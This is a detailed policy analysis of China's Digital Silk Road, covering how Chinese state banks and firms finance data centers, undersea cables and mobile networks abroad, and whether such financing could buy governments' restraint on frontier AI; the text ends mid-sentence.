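# The Digital Silk Road and Chinese-financed data infrastructure as inducements for restraint on frontier AI

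## What the Digital Silk Road is and what it would mean to buy restraint with it

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program for building and financing infrastructure in other countries. President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in 2013, during visits to Central Asia and Southeast Asia, and in its early years the money went mostly into railways, ports, roads and power plants. On the digital side, Chinese companies with state support have laid undersea cables, built mobile networks and data centers, and sold cloud services, surveillance systems and lately artificial intelligence across Asia, Africa and Latin America. These projects often don't carry the Digital Silk Road name.

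China has been Africa's main outside source of such infrastructure for a decade, according to The Cairo Review's *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future*. Beijing therefore has something that partner governments want. In return, it might be able to ask them to promise to stay out of the race to build the most powerful AI systems, although such a promise has little to do with cables. No known loan, contract or Chinese policy document offers infrastructure on those terms, so the bargain remains a hypothesis.

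### How the name came, went and partly returned

Chinese companies worked abroad long before the initiative existed. *China's digital expansion in the Global South*, a review of 75 studies, recounts that Huawei, now the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, entered the African market in 1998, and that a government policy called "Going Out" backed it and other technology firms overseas from 1999. The idea of a silk road for information had appeared by December 2014, in the Development Research Center's *Silk Roads* (2014). It became policy in March 2015, when the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued the first blueprint for the Belt and Road together with the foreign and commerce ministries. That blueprint, the NDRC's *Vision and Actions on Jointly Building Silk Road Economic Belt* (2015), has one short paragraph on telecommunications,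 after those on transport and energy. It calls for an "Information Silk Road" of cross-border optical cables, undersea cables between continents and satellite links.

The Digital Silk Road got its present name in 2017. In a speech that May, Xi urged partner countries to cooperate on AI, quantum computing, cloud computing and smart cities and turn them into "a digital silk road of the 21st century" (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2017). That December, at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China launched a digital economy initiative with Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *China, neighbors to boost telecom infrastructure* (Ma, 2017) linked the initiative to the new name. The official summary, the Belt and Road Portal's *Initiative on Belt and Road digital economy cooperation launched*, lists better broadband, e-commerce, support for start-ups and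 "transparent digital economy policies", but mentions no duty to refrain from anything.

By 2019 Chinese officials were presenting the Digital Silk Road as an initiative in its own right. They later said less about it, as the United States was pressing other governments to keep Huawei out of their networks and a label associated with the Chinese state had become a handicap for companies bidding abroad. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, found that at least 146 countries had signed memoranda to join the Belt and Road but only 16 had signed one for the Digital Silk Road, none of them after 2020. Provincial governments in China kept using the label. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, cites a dataset with 21 central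 plans on the subject between 2015 and 2019, and 42 provincial documents in 2021 alone.

In October 2023 Xi spoke of a shift from "hard" to "soft connectivity", meaning from cables and towers toward services, standards and rules. The same month China and thirteen partners launched a second digital economy initiative, with 20 items including modern farming, smart manufacturing and online public services. The partners joined on a "voluntary and non-binding basis", according to Xinhua Silk Road's *Beijing Initiative on Belt and Road International Digital Economy Cooperation launched* (2023). Only Laos and Thailand remained from the six partners in the first initiative, launched in 2017. Those missing included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have the money to attempt large AI projects of their own.

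The two think tanks disagree on whether the name itself came back. Thibaut sees a renewed surge in official rhetoric in 2024 and 2025, while Chilukuri and Scanlon find fewer mentions since 2022. Much of the gap probably comes from their sources, since Thibaut draws heavily on speeches and forums, while Chilukuri and Scanlon counted policy documents and intergovernmental agreements. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 partly supports both findings. In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, the Belt and Road chapter includes both kinds of connectivity, AI as a new area for cooperation and a push for Chinese standards abroad, but it does not use the name Digital Silk Road.

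### A program, a label, or expansion that the state makes possible

Some analysts, Thibaut writes, see the Digital Silk Road as a strategy directed by China's senior leaders, while others see it as a loose political label that officials and companies apply to projects they wanted anyway. There is evidence for both views. Chinese state banks have lent foreign governments money that was then spent on equipment from Huawei and its smaller, partly state-owned rival ZTE, which looks like coordination. But Tencent and Alibaba, two large internet companies, relabeled their existing investments in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to win political support. The companies also do not always act together or do what Beijing wants. ZTE complained publicly when Huawei won a contract in Ecuador for which ZTE had been the lowest bidder. In Gilgit-Baltistan, a part of Pakistan next to the sensitive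 Chinese region of Xinjiang, Beijing wanted digital investment, but the projects stalled because the companies considered the market too small.

Chilukuri and Scanlon define the Digital Silk Road as the "state-enabled" spread of Chinese digital infrastructure and technology in foreign markets. State support includes domestic subsidies, which let a company undercut its rivals abroad, as well as training, work on technical standards, high-level diplomacy and direct loans. They argue that counting only the projects labeled "Digital Silk Road" would badly understate the state's role. That seems right, but their definition could overstate it, because Beijing subsidizes so much of its technology industry that almost any Chinese router or camera installed abroad could qualify.

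The size of the Digital Silk Road depends on what is counted as part of it. It has 16 members if membership requires a signed memorandum. If projects or investments by Chinese technology and telecommunications firms are enough, it reached at least 165 countries in 2022, including Britain. Estimates of the money range from $17 billion for projects completed by 2019 to $200 billion invested by 2018. *China's digital expansion in the Global South* warns that it is often unclear whether such figures cover actual or intended spending, and whether they include private money. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by Chilukuri and Scanlon, estimates that only about a tenth of the projects between 2015 and 2022 involved direct state lending.

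The definition also matters for a bargain over AI because a government can offer only what it controls. Beijing can grant or refuse a loan from a state bank. It has less say over whether a private cloud company opens a data center in Jakarta for paying customers, though it has some influence over every large Chinese company because the Communist Party keeps cells inside companies and the law gives the state access to their data. The most useful definition is therefore state-supported digital infrastructure abroad, with or without the Digital Silk Road label, and the largest published totals overstate what China could offer.

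### Why China builds networks abroad

Chinese officials and state media present the Digital Silk Road as help for development. *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes cheap, lightweight AI for countries that cannot afford more expensive systems. Its examples include Cambodian shrimp farmers who more than tripled their income per hectare. China Diplomacy (2026), an official outlet, says the Digital Silk Road lets partners develop "their own digital ecosystems", while proprietary foreign systems risk making them dependent. There are some real benefits, and The Cairo Review counts at least 38 African countries that have worked with Chinese companies on fiber networks, data centers or technical capacity. But one study of Chinese policy papers written for domestic readers found little about what partner countries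 would gain.

Analysts outside China tend to see commerce as the main motive for the Digital Silk Road. Rich countries have restricted Huawei and other Chinese suppliers on security grounds, so the markets still open to them matter more. Chinese factories also produce more than China can absorb. In 2015 excess capacity in the fiber-optics industry was above 50 percent, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, and the State Council, China's cabinet, recommended looking for buyers abroad.

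China also has a security motive for the Digital Silk Road. American and allied firms hold 70 percent of the world's cloud market and built more than 90 percent of its undersea cables. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing how much surveillance this position allowed. Beijing values networks outside American control even where they earn little.

Diplomatic motives are harder to separate from commercial ones, but there is some evidence that they matter on their own. Researchers who traced Chinese aid for information technology in Africa found that it went to almost every country, and that the size of the local telecommunications market did not explain the pattern, as it would have if the only aim were to win customers. Smaller and poorer countries received a good deal of aid, as did countries rich in natural resources.

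Keeping partner countries away from advanced AI is not among the motives given in either the official account or the critical ones. It even conflicts with the motive of selling surplus equipment, because a government with that motive gains from the sale itself and has reason to avoid conditions that might drive the buyer to another supplier.

### What restraint on frontier AI would involve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the effort to train them. Training one means running enormous amounts of data through thousands of AI accelerators, chips built for these calculations, often for months. The processing capacity available for training or running models is called compute. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so a country can use AI in its banks, hospitals and ministries without ever training a frontier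 model. Most of China's partners are in that position, and Chinese suppliers have done little to change it. Aspen Digital's *AI Geopolitics Beyond the US-China Rivalry* describes these suppliers as concentrating on infrastructure and ready-made services rather than on helping host countries develop AI themselves.

Restraint is a government's commitment not to develop frontier AI, or to do so only within agreed limits. People who fear that very capable systems could escape human control, or give criminals and armies dangerous new tools, have reason to want many governments to make this commitment, because developers may move elsewhere if only a few states accept limits. The commitment would not stop anyone from using AI on a farm or in a port. Its drafters would have to decide what to measure, such as the compute used in a training run, and whether to cover foreign companies that train models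 in the country.

### Payment, goodwill and dependence

An inducement is a benefit that one party gives on condition that the other does something or refrains from it. A Chinese state bank would be paying for restraint if it lent a government money for a national data center on the written condition that nobody trains frontier models in the country. To work, the inducement needs a stated condition, a way to check compliance, and something the lender can still withhold if the borrower breaks its word. Withholding is difficult with infrastructure because the borrower keeps the data center once it is built, so the lender would have to pay in stages or tie the condition to services that continue for years.

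Conditional offers like this exist in technology policy. Chilukuri and Scanlon propose one for Washington, which would speed up approvals and support for countries that meet certain criteria, including removing digital infrastructure linked to China. Chinese loans require the borrower to spend the money with Chinese contractors, but they generally lack the demands about economic or social policy that Western lenders have made. The Cairo Review likewise finds no explicit governance conditions in Chinese digital projects in Africa, and the 2015 blueprint lists non-interference in other countries' internal affairs among its principles. A clause on frontier AI would depart from this approach, though Beijing could perhaps present it as an agreement between equals.

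Goodwill has no condition attached. A government that is pleased with its new network, or hopes for another, may side with China at the United Nations without being asked. Thibaut thinks that countries with Digital Silk Road projects may be more receptive to Chinese positions there, and Chilukuri and Scanlon cite studies in which Chinese infrastructure and finance often accompany closer diplomatic alignment. The causation could also run the other way, since friendly governments attract projects. And voting for a resolution is a very small concession. Giving up an AI program the government cares about would be a much larger one, and gratitude seems a weak reason to make it.

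A host country becomes dependent on a supplier when its ministries already run on equipment and software that only that supplier can maintain. The supplier, or Beijing acting through it, can then threaten to withhold spare parts, updates or repairs, even if no contract provides for this. The threat grows after construction, as changing supplier becomes more expensive. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Huawei's place in the AI systems of several Southeast Asian, African and Latin American countries already gives Beijing leverage over how they deploy technology. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, warns that China's AI offers could bind partners more tightly than Belt and Road debt did. However, there is no known case in which China has used such leverage to stop a partner's AI program.

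A host that refuses a payment forgoes a new benefit, while one that defies a supplier it depends on may lose services its offices already need. The prospect of such threats also makes a payment less attractive, because a careful government will value a data center less, or buy half of it from someone else, if it expects the builder to use it as leverage later. From outside, though, the cases can look the same. A country that accepts a Huawei data center and then drops its plan for a large national model may have done so in exchange for the data center, as a favor to China, under threat, or because it ran out of money for chips. Only a condition recorded in a loan agreement or negotiating record, or a benefit that China visibly withdrew after a breach, would show that the country had agreed to restraint in exchange for the data center.

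Beijing publicly offers other countries more AI. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 encourages AI companies to expand abroad and, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's summary, *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)*, foresees AI application centers in Belt and Road countries. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. In September, Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South*. These offers don't rule out a bargain over frontier AI. A government could take Chinese models for everyday use and promise not to train larger ones of its own. But if it had no means of training them anyway,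 it would give up little by promising, and whoever paid for the promise would gain little.

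## How Chinese-built digital projects are paid for

When a Chinese state bank finances a data center abroad, it normally lends to the host government, which repays the loan over about 20 years. The money goes to the Chinese company doing the work. The size of the loan is therefore a poor measure of what China has given and what it could ask for in return.

### Kenya's data center, from proposal to repayment

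Kenya's national data center is in Konza, a planned technology city about 60 kilometers from Nairobi. AidData, a research lab at the university William & Mary in Virginia, has compiled the project's public loan terms and history. According to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan for Konza Data Centre*, Huawei and Kenya's ICT ministry proposed the project in 2017 and signed a commercial contract that June. Besides the data center, the contract included 23,000 virtual desktops, 130 smartboards for video conferences, and street cameras, according to the Konza Technopolis Development Authority's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026).

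The loan came almost two years after the contract. Lending of this kind usually starts with a framework agreement between the two governments, which names the project and leaves the detailed terms for later. In April 2019 Kenya's finance ministry signed the loan agreement with the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), one of China's two main policy banks, which are state banks that lend for government purposes. The bank agreed to lend RMB 1.225 billion, about $180 million at the time, at a fixed interest rate of 2 percent. Kenya would pay a 0.5 percent fee on money it had not yet drawn, begin repaying principal after seven years, and finish in September 2038.

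It seems common for a government to choose its contractor before it has the money. For a national fiber network, Kenya signed contracts with Huawei in 2010 and 2014 and the matching China Eximbank loans in 2012 and 2016. Zambia signed with Huawei for three data centers in January 2015 and with the bank that March. In both countries the loans covered the whole price of a contract with a named company, so there was nothing left to put out to tender. James Opiyo Wandayi, a Kenyan member of parliament, complained in 2021 that he and his colleagues could find no open tender for the later phases of the fiber network. Officials had cited "government-to-government" procurement, which he said did not exist in Kenyan law. Zambia's Anti-Corruption Commission reportedly investigated the award to Huawei.

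A policy bank pays out the loan in stages. In Zambia, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $65.4 million loan for Phase I of Smart Zambia*, the contract gave Huawei 30 percent in advance, 50 percent on delivery and 20 percent once the government accepted the finished work. At Konza, Kenya had drawn about RMB 602 million, roughly half the loan, by June 2022, when the whole project was due to be complete. The Konza authority's accounts show that the National Treasury passes project funds directly to the contractors. By June 2025 the data center was finished, but some of the smart-city equipment was not. Such loans therefore already include the staged payments that a condition on AI would need.

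Kenya's first repayment of principal on the Konza data center loan fell due in March 2026. The national government is the borrower, so it owes the money whether or not the data center earns any. The loan was worth about KSh 17 billion when Kenya signed it, a small part of the country's total debt to China Eximbank, which was KSh 735.8 billion in June 2024 according to the National Treasury's *Public Debt Stock and External Debt Register FY 2023 24 Audited* (2025). AidData notes that later debt restructuring agreements covered the Konza loan. Kenya is now looking for a private investor to finance the data center's expansion and run it for a fixed period, and a government unit approved the proposal in December 2025, according to TechTrendsKE's *Konza's Data Centre Was Built for the State*.

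The financing of Senegal's national data center, at Diamniadio outside Dakar, is harder to trace. In February 2018 the government signed for a loan of RMB 1.05 billion and a grant of RMB 200 million, which together paid for a package that also included a submarine cable, public Wi-Fi and police technology. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan for Phase 1* lists 2 percent interest, a 20-year term and a five-year grace period, but these are AidData's assumptions about a typical loan of this kind. The amount spent on the data center is also unclear. When it opened in 2021, Senegal put the loan behind it at $83.3 million, and Nyabiage's *China promotes 'digital silk road' as solution to Africa's data needs* gave its cost as $79 million. Senegal's finance ministry lists a $150 million loan from August 2018, and researchers at Boston University list one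 of $148 million from 2021. Either could be separate money or the same money under another date. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 530 million government concessional loan for Phase 3* describes a 2015 loan that also included a data center at Diamniadio, so a total of Chinese lending to Senegal could easily count the same data center twice.

### Loans, credits and company money

Konza's loan is a government concessional loan, the cheapest kind that China Eximbank offers. *How China Lends* (2021), by Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, is the largest published study of Chinese state lenders' loan contracts. It covers 100 contracts, worth $36.6 billion in all, that 24 countries signed between 2000 and 2020. Thirteen of the contracts financed communications projects. Thirty-six were government concessional loans, which averaged about $80 million.

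An export buyer's credit is a loan to a foreign customer for buying Chinese goods or services. China Eximbank offers a subsidized version, the preferential buyer's credit, for larger projects. The 30 preferential credits in the sample averaged about $300 million. Both kinds of subsidized loan usually carry a fixed rate of 2 or 3 percent. An ordinary buyer's credit costs more, usually a floating market rate plus 2 or 3 percentage points. China Development Bank, the other main policy bank, also lends on market terms. It accounts for only eight of the contracts but 44 percent of the money.

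With supplier credit, a company such as Huawei delivers the equipment and lets the customer pay later. The customer owes the company instead of a bank, although the Chinese state may still support the deal financially. Henry Tugendhat, an analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management*, said that credit from China Development Bank allows Huawei to offer such terms.

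State-owned commercial banks such as the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) charge closer to market rates and take more precautions. In 2017 ICBC and China Eximbank lent $659 million for a port in Sierra Leone at 3.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. The government guaranteed the loan, and the borrower had to buy insurance from Sinosure, a Chinese state insurer, covering 95 percent of the loan and its interest.

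A company can also finance a data center with its own capital, called equity. It then owns the data center and earns its money back from customers. The host government does not own the data center, and it takes on no debt unless it has guaranteed the company's income. Equity financing may involve no contract between governments, and so no obvious place to attach a political condition.

### What the lenders write into their contracts

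China Eximbank's standard confidentiality clause forbids the borrower to reveal any of the loan's terms without the bank's consent, unless the law requires it. Gelpern and colleagues found such a clause in only one of 37 China Eximbank contracts from before 2014, but in every later one. Many of the 142 contracts they compared from Cameroon's other lenders also had confidentiality clauses, but most bound the lender, and only two were comparable with the Chinese ones. The legal exception probably explains why Konza's terms are public. Kenyan law requires the treasury to report the terms of every new loan to parliament, as it did in *Report On All New Loans*, published by Mzalendo, a group that monitors parliament. In a country with no such law, a loan condition about AI could stay secret for years.

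Chinese lenders also want collateral. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found that they much prefer cash to the ports and power plants that people usually fear they will seize. The study covers 620 secured loans to public borrowers in 57 developing countries between 2000 and 2021, worth $418 billion in 2021 dollars. These loans make up 46 percent of all Chinese state lending to such borrowers, and the share could be higher because the study counted only well-documented loans. Typically a state company in the borrowing country sells oil, copper or cocoa to a Chinese buyer, and the proceeds go into a bank account in China that the lender can watch and draw on.

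China Development Bank secured 68 percent of its lending in this way, and China Eximbank secured 23 percent. The practice has continued, with 45 percent of the 2022 to 2025 contracts in a newer collection involving collateral. That collection now holds 371 contracts from 60 countries, according to Reuters' *China's collateral demands curbing emerging countries' ability to manage finances, study shows* (2025).

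Kenya's fiber network project used such an account, though unusually it was at a Kenyan bank. AidData's *China Eximbank provides supplemental RMB 650 million government concessional loan for Phase 2* describes a 2017 agreement that required Kenya's ICT Authority to keep a dollar reserve worth at least RMB 22.2 million, rising to RMB 107.6 million while Kenya was repaying both loans. All revenue from the network was to go into a second account. Auditors later found that the authority had kept the reserve above the minimum.

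The loan agreement was based on Kenya selling spare capacity and repaying the bank from the proceeds, but a government audit found that nobody had billed the users in five years. Telkom Kenya, which maintained part of the network, admitted collecting about KSh 1.7 billion from internet providers. It passed none of this on, saying maintenance had cost more. Taxpayers covered the repayments to the bank, which was also protected by the reserve.

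Almost all the Chinese contracts in *How China Lends* contain a cross-default clause, which lets the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower defaults on a debt to someone else. Commercial banks everywhere use the same clause, but only 11 percent of the contracts with institutions such as the World Bank had one. In three of seven China Development Bank contracts, the bank could also demand repayment if the host government acted against the interests of Chinese companies or other Chinese entities in the country, even those with no connection to the loan.

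In Argentina, a related clause let the bank cancel its $2 billion railway loan if the country backed out of a separate $4.7 billion loan for two dams in Patagonia. When a new government tried to cancel the dams on environmental grounds, the bank threatened to cancel the railway loan, and the government quickly gave way. This is good evidence that a Chinese lender can use one project to change a decision about another. But the bank was protecting a contract that Argentina had already signed, and using a loan to extract a promise about AI would be a bigger step.

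More than 90 percent of the contracts also let the lender cancel and demand repayment after certain changes of law or policy in either country. China Eximbank's usual wording limits this to changes that make it "impossible" for one side to perform its obligations. But in four of five of its ordinary, unsubsidized loans, the bank could end the loan if it decided that lending had become contrary to a directive from any agency, which could presumably include a Chinese one. Every China Development Bank contract in the sample treats a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default.

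A lender that wanted to discourage frontier AI could therefore use the same kind of contract and add the training of a model above some size to the events that count as default. The 100 contracts are weak evidence on whether any lender has done so, since the latest dates from 2020, when few governments were thinking about frontier AI. Gelpern and colleagues also had little information about how often Chinese banks enforce their clauses, and they suspect that some exist mainly as a deterrent.

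### How much of a loan is a gift

A cheap loan is partly a gift, because the borrower pays less interest than it otherwise would. Economists measure the gift by subtracting what all the future repayments are worth today from the amount lent. They call the difference, as a share of the loan, the grant element.

For example, a borrower with a $100 million loan at 2 percent over 20 years, with five years' grace, pays only interest for the first five years, at $2 million a year. From year 6 to year 20 it also repays $6.67 million of principal each year, and the interest falls as the debt shrinks. It pays back $126 million in all. But a later payment is worth less today than an earlier one of the same size. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the value today of a payment due in *t* years is its amount divided by 1.05 to the power *t*. The principal payments are therefore worth $54.22 million today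 and the interest $18.31 million, for a total of $72.53 million. The remaining $27.47 million of the loan is in effect a gift, so the grant element is about 27 percent.

This assumes that the borrower receives equipment worth $100 million. A tied loan, which the borrower must spend on goods or services from the lender's country, may not buy that much, especially if only one company can bid. If 15 percent of the contract price were an overcharge, the same equipment would have cost $85 million in an open competition. The repayments would stay the same, but the gift would fall to $12.47 million, or about 12 percent of the loan. An overcharge of about 27 percent would eliminate the gift.

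| Discount rate | Fair value of the equipment | Repayments in today's money | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $100 million | $72.5 million | 27 percent |
| 5 percent | $85 million | $72.5 million | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | $100 million | $45.2 million | 55 percent |
| 10 percent | $85 million | $45.2 million | 40 percent |

The overcharge is only an illustration. Chinese subsidies could instead let Huawei bid below the market price, in which case the host government receives more than the loan terms suggest. Without competing bids, it is hard to tell whether a project was priced above or below the market.

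The discount rate matters even more than the price. AidData gives Konza's loan a grant element of 55.6 percent, which matches a discount rate of 10 percent. At 5 percent, the rate the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use, it would be about 28 percent. Both institutions generally call a loan concessional only if its grant element is at least 35 percent, so Konza's loan would not qualify. Senegal's package might, because it included a grant as well as a loan. Its combined grant element was about 39 percent if AidData's assumptions about the terms are right.

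Both rates are valid, because a 2 percent loan is worth more to a government that would otherwise borrow at 10 percent than to one that could borrow at 5 percent. Chinese state banks can borrow at far lower rates than most African treasuries, so a concessional loan can be worth much more to the borrower than it costs the lender. That makes it an attractive way to pay for a promise. Still, on the terms worked out above, a $100 million data center is an offer worth perhaps $12 million to $55 million.

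### Less money from policy banks

China's policy banks have become more cautious. Slower growth and tighter budgets at home led Beijing to shift from very large state-backed projects to what officials call "small yet smart" ones, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. Technology suits that approach because it costs less than railways and dams. Gelpern and colleagues later noted that China Development Bank's lending to developing countries had fallen sharply in recent years.

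Kenya's National Treasury, for example, drew KSh 10.9 billion from China Eximbank in the year to June 2024 and repaid KSh 100.1 billion of principal, about nine times as much. By December 2025 Kenya's debt to China had fallen to KSh 628.7 billion, according to the Treasury's *External Debt Dashboard*. Kenya paid China $486.4 million in principal and interest in the second half of 2025, Finance in Africa reports. China Eximbank is still lending to Kenya, which signed a new yuan-denominated loan with the bank in October 2025 for equipment in technical colleges.

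Chinese companies have taken over much of the initiative in digital projects. Thibaut describes deals in which they bring in policy banks, or go-betweens such as overseas Chinese chambers of commerce, to spread the risk and speed up the sale. It is hard to tell how much company money has replaced state loans, because the largest totals cover much more than digital projects. The AidData report *Chasing China*, as summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, counts $2.2 trillion in loans and grants from 1,193 Chinese state lenders and donors to rich and poor countries between 2000 and 2023. Only a fifth of that went to Belt and Road infrastructure in the developing world, and digital projects are only part of that fifth.

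Because China's policy banks are lending less, Beijing has fewer new loans that it could make conditional on restraint on frontier AI. But many governments now pay China more each year than they receive from it, or soon will, and a country in Kenya's position might value a few years' relief from repayments more than a second data center.

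## Undersea cables and mobile networks

Host governments rarely have to borrow for an undersea cable, because telecommunications and internet companies usually pay for it. Senegal, whose Chinese loan package included a cable, was an exception. According to TeleGeography, a firm that tracks the industry, the 596 cables in service worldwide carry more than 99 percent of data between continents. Sending the same data by satellite costs an estimated 2,800 times as much.

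### Who controls a cable

Traditionally, the telecommunications operators along a route form a consortium to build a cable. They choose a builder, share the cost, and each take responsibility for the landing in their own country. A large cable costs several hundred million dollars. A single company can also commission a cable and sell capacity to others. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon increasingly commission cables to link their data centers, and content providers used 74 percent of the world's international capacity in 2024. Mauldin (2025) writes in *The Global Submarine Cable Network* that it is increasingly difficult to finance a new cable without one of these four companies.

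An undersea cable's owners decide where it goes and who may use it. A hostile owner could refuse to sell capacity to a country, but it would have more trouble cutting off customers who had already bought long-term rights to particular fibers.

Four companies build most undersea cables: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China, which was called Huawei Marine until Huawei sold it in 2020. The builder makes and lays the cable, then hands it over to the owner, who runs it. After that, the builder has little control over it. US officials feared that HMN Tech could hide surveillance equipment inside a cable, though they offered no public evidence. Chilukuri and Scanlon consider the risk of tampering with the cable itself low, because the operator would soon notice and the data is usually encrypted.

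An undersea cable joins the national network at a landing station near the coast. A local operator often runs the station, so the host country can itself disconnect the cable. Its government can also refuse to let a cable land. The United States refused cables that would have linked it to Hong Kong, and their owners had to abandon all or part of at least three projects. Analysys Mason's *Importance of submarine cables for the US economy* (2026) puts the wasted investment at $500 million to $1 billion.

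Cables break about 200 times a year worldwide, mostly by accident. A repair ship hooks the damaged cable, brings both ends to the surface and splices in a new piece. Owners pay for this through maintenance agreements, which either cover many cables in a region or bind one owner to one ship operator. Repairs typically start about a month and a half after the fault, often because the ship has to wait for a permit from the coastal state. Constable, Mauldin and Burdette (2025), in *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance*, report that some governments are considering repair ships of their own because they don't want to rely on foreign companies.

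### PEACE, a cable with a Chinese owner and builder

The PEACE (Pakistan and East Africa Connecting Europe) cable runs from Singapore to Marseille, with branches to East Africa, the Gulf and the Mediterranean. A subsidiary of Hengtong Group, a private Chinese company, owns the cable, according to Developing Telecoms' *PEACE subsea cable activated from Singapore to France says CMI*. Planning began in 2018, and HMN Tech built the cable. The main segments, linking Pakistan, Kenya, Egypt and France, entered commercial use in December 2022, and the Singapore segment followed in August 2024, according to HMN Tech (2024).

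The Hengtong subsidiary chose the builder, but it needed a local partner at each landing point. Its partner in Pakistan was the internet provider Cybernet, and its partners in Marseille were the French operator Orange and PCCW Global of Hong Kong. Telecom Egypt provided two landing stations and the land route between them under an agreement worth $45 million over the cable's life, according to Converge Digest's *Telecom Egypt signs PEACE subsea cable* (2019). Local operators own the branches to Cyprus, Malta, Tunisia and Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, according to Submarine Cable Map's *PEACE Cable*.

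PEACE therefore gives Beijing little leverage over any one country. Beijing could press the owner to stop selling capacity to Kenya, but TechCentral reports that PEACE was the sixth cable to land there and that Telkom Kenya operates and maintains five of the six. Egypt could respond to such pressure by blocking the land route that the cable needs to reach Europe. Customers can also choose their own equipment for the ends of the cable, so they don't have to keep buying from HMN Tech.

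### How the United States won the SeaMeWe-6 contract

SeaMeWe-6 will run from Singapore to France. More than a dozen companies were paying for it, among them Microsoft, Orange, Singapore's Singtel, India's Bharti Airtel and three Chinese state-owned operators. According to a 2023 Reuters investigation reprinted by Prothom Alo, HMN Tech bid about $500 million to build the cable and SubCom bid about $750 million. In mid-2020 the companies verbally agreed to choose HMN Tech.

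The US government then tried to change their minds. Its Trade and Development Agency offered five operators along the route training grants totaling $3.8 million in return for choosing SubCom. Ambassadors in at least six countries wrote to local operators, and diplomats warned that Washington might soon impose sanctions on HMN Tech. Sanctions would prevent American technology companies, likely the biggest customers, from using the cable. By the end of 2020, several members had doubts.

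In February 2021 SubCom cut its price for the SeaMeWe-6 cable to about $600 million, and HMN Tech cut its price to $475 million. China Telecom and China Mobile, which were to own 20 percent of the cable between them, threatened to leave and take tens of millions of dollars with them. The majority still voted for SubCom in late 2021. The two Chinese companies withdrew, and operators from Malaysia and Indonesia joined. Three people involved said that Beijing would not approve the companies' participation with SubCom as builder. China Unicom stayed. Submarine Cable Map's *SeaMeWe-6* lists it as one of 16 owners and gives 2027 as the year the cable is expected to enter service.

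The American grants were inducements because each depended on a particular choice. But they came to only 3 percent of the $125 million difference between the final bids, and the operators who wavered were mostly afraid of sanctions. China also made a threat, which failed because other investors could replace the money. Washington had the stronger position because the cable's likely customers were American. It also needed only one easily verified decision from the consortium, whereas a promise to stay out of frontier AI would have to hold for years.

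### HMN Tech's share of the world's cables

American and allied companies built more than 90 percent of the world's undersea cables by Chilukuri and Scanlon's count, but HMN Tech's share looks much larger in some years than it does overall.

| What is counted | HMN Tech's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All undersea cable in place by 2025 | 7 percent | Chilukuri and Scanlon |
| Cable entering service in the four years to early 2023, by length | 18 percent | Prothom Alo |
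| New cables, 2020 to 2024 | Nearly 20 percent | Chilukuri and Scanlon |
| Cable under development in early 2023, by length | 7 percent | Prothom Alo |
| Forecast for the coming years, made in 2025 | Perhaps 5 percent | Chilukuri and Scanlon |

The figures are compatible because cables have a design life of at least 25 years, so the total includes many from before HMN Tech started in 2008. The company then grew quickly until its orders declined, which TeleGeography attributes to American pressure. TeleGeography expects most of HMN Tech's future cables to be short regional ones, like Indonesia's PASELA cable, which the company won in early 2026. Chinese operators still commission their own cables. *Chinese firm launches Hong Kong-Cambodia cable link as mainland leverages city* (Chen, 2026) reports that China Unicom opened one in July.

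Some of China's strongest leverage over cables comes from its claims in the South China Sea. It delayed a license for a cable between Singapore and Japan, citing fears that NEC would insert spying equipment, according to two consultants on the project. Mauldin notes that some suppliers obtained permits from both China and the Philippines for the same stretch of water, and that some major suppliers stopped working in the area. New cables without Chinese involvement tend to take a longer route around the South China Sea.

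MViSTA, a $400 million cable with US backing, will link Vietnam, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand from late 2028. Its developers excluded Chinese bidders, according to *US-backed SEA data cable to pick NEC or Alcatel as supplier* (2026). Yet in 2025 Vietnam gave Huawei and ZTE contracts for parts of its 5G network, so excluding Chinese companies from a country's cables does not necessarily keep them out of its other networks.

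### What a mobile equipment maker keeps after the sale

A phone connects by radio to a base station, a set of antennas and radio equipment on a mast or roof. Fiber or a microwave link carries the traffic to the core network. Computers there identify the subscriber, direct calls and data, and pass internet traffic on, often to an undersea cable. The mobile operator owns or leases the network but buys the equipment from a maker such as Huawei, which stays involved long after the sale.

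Network equipment runs on its maker's software, so the operator depends on the maker for updates that fix security holes or add features. Spare circuit boards usually have to come from the maker too, because other companies' boards will not fit. Operators also commonly let the maker's engineers log in remotely to find faults, and some pay the maker to run the network for them.

If Huawei withdrew its support, phones would probably still work the next day. The network would get worse over months or years, as parts failed and security holes stayed open, and the operator would struggle to expand it. Someone misusing maintenance access could do harm much faster, because a person who can change the core network's settings can also shut the network down. A country's exposure depends on how many spares its operators hold and how closely they supervise outside engineers. Operators rarely publish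 the contracts that would show this.

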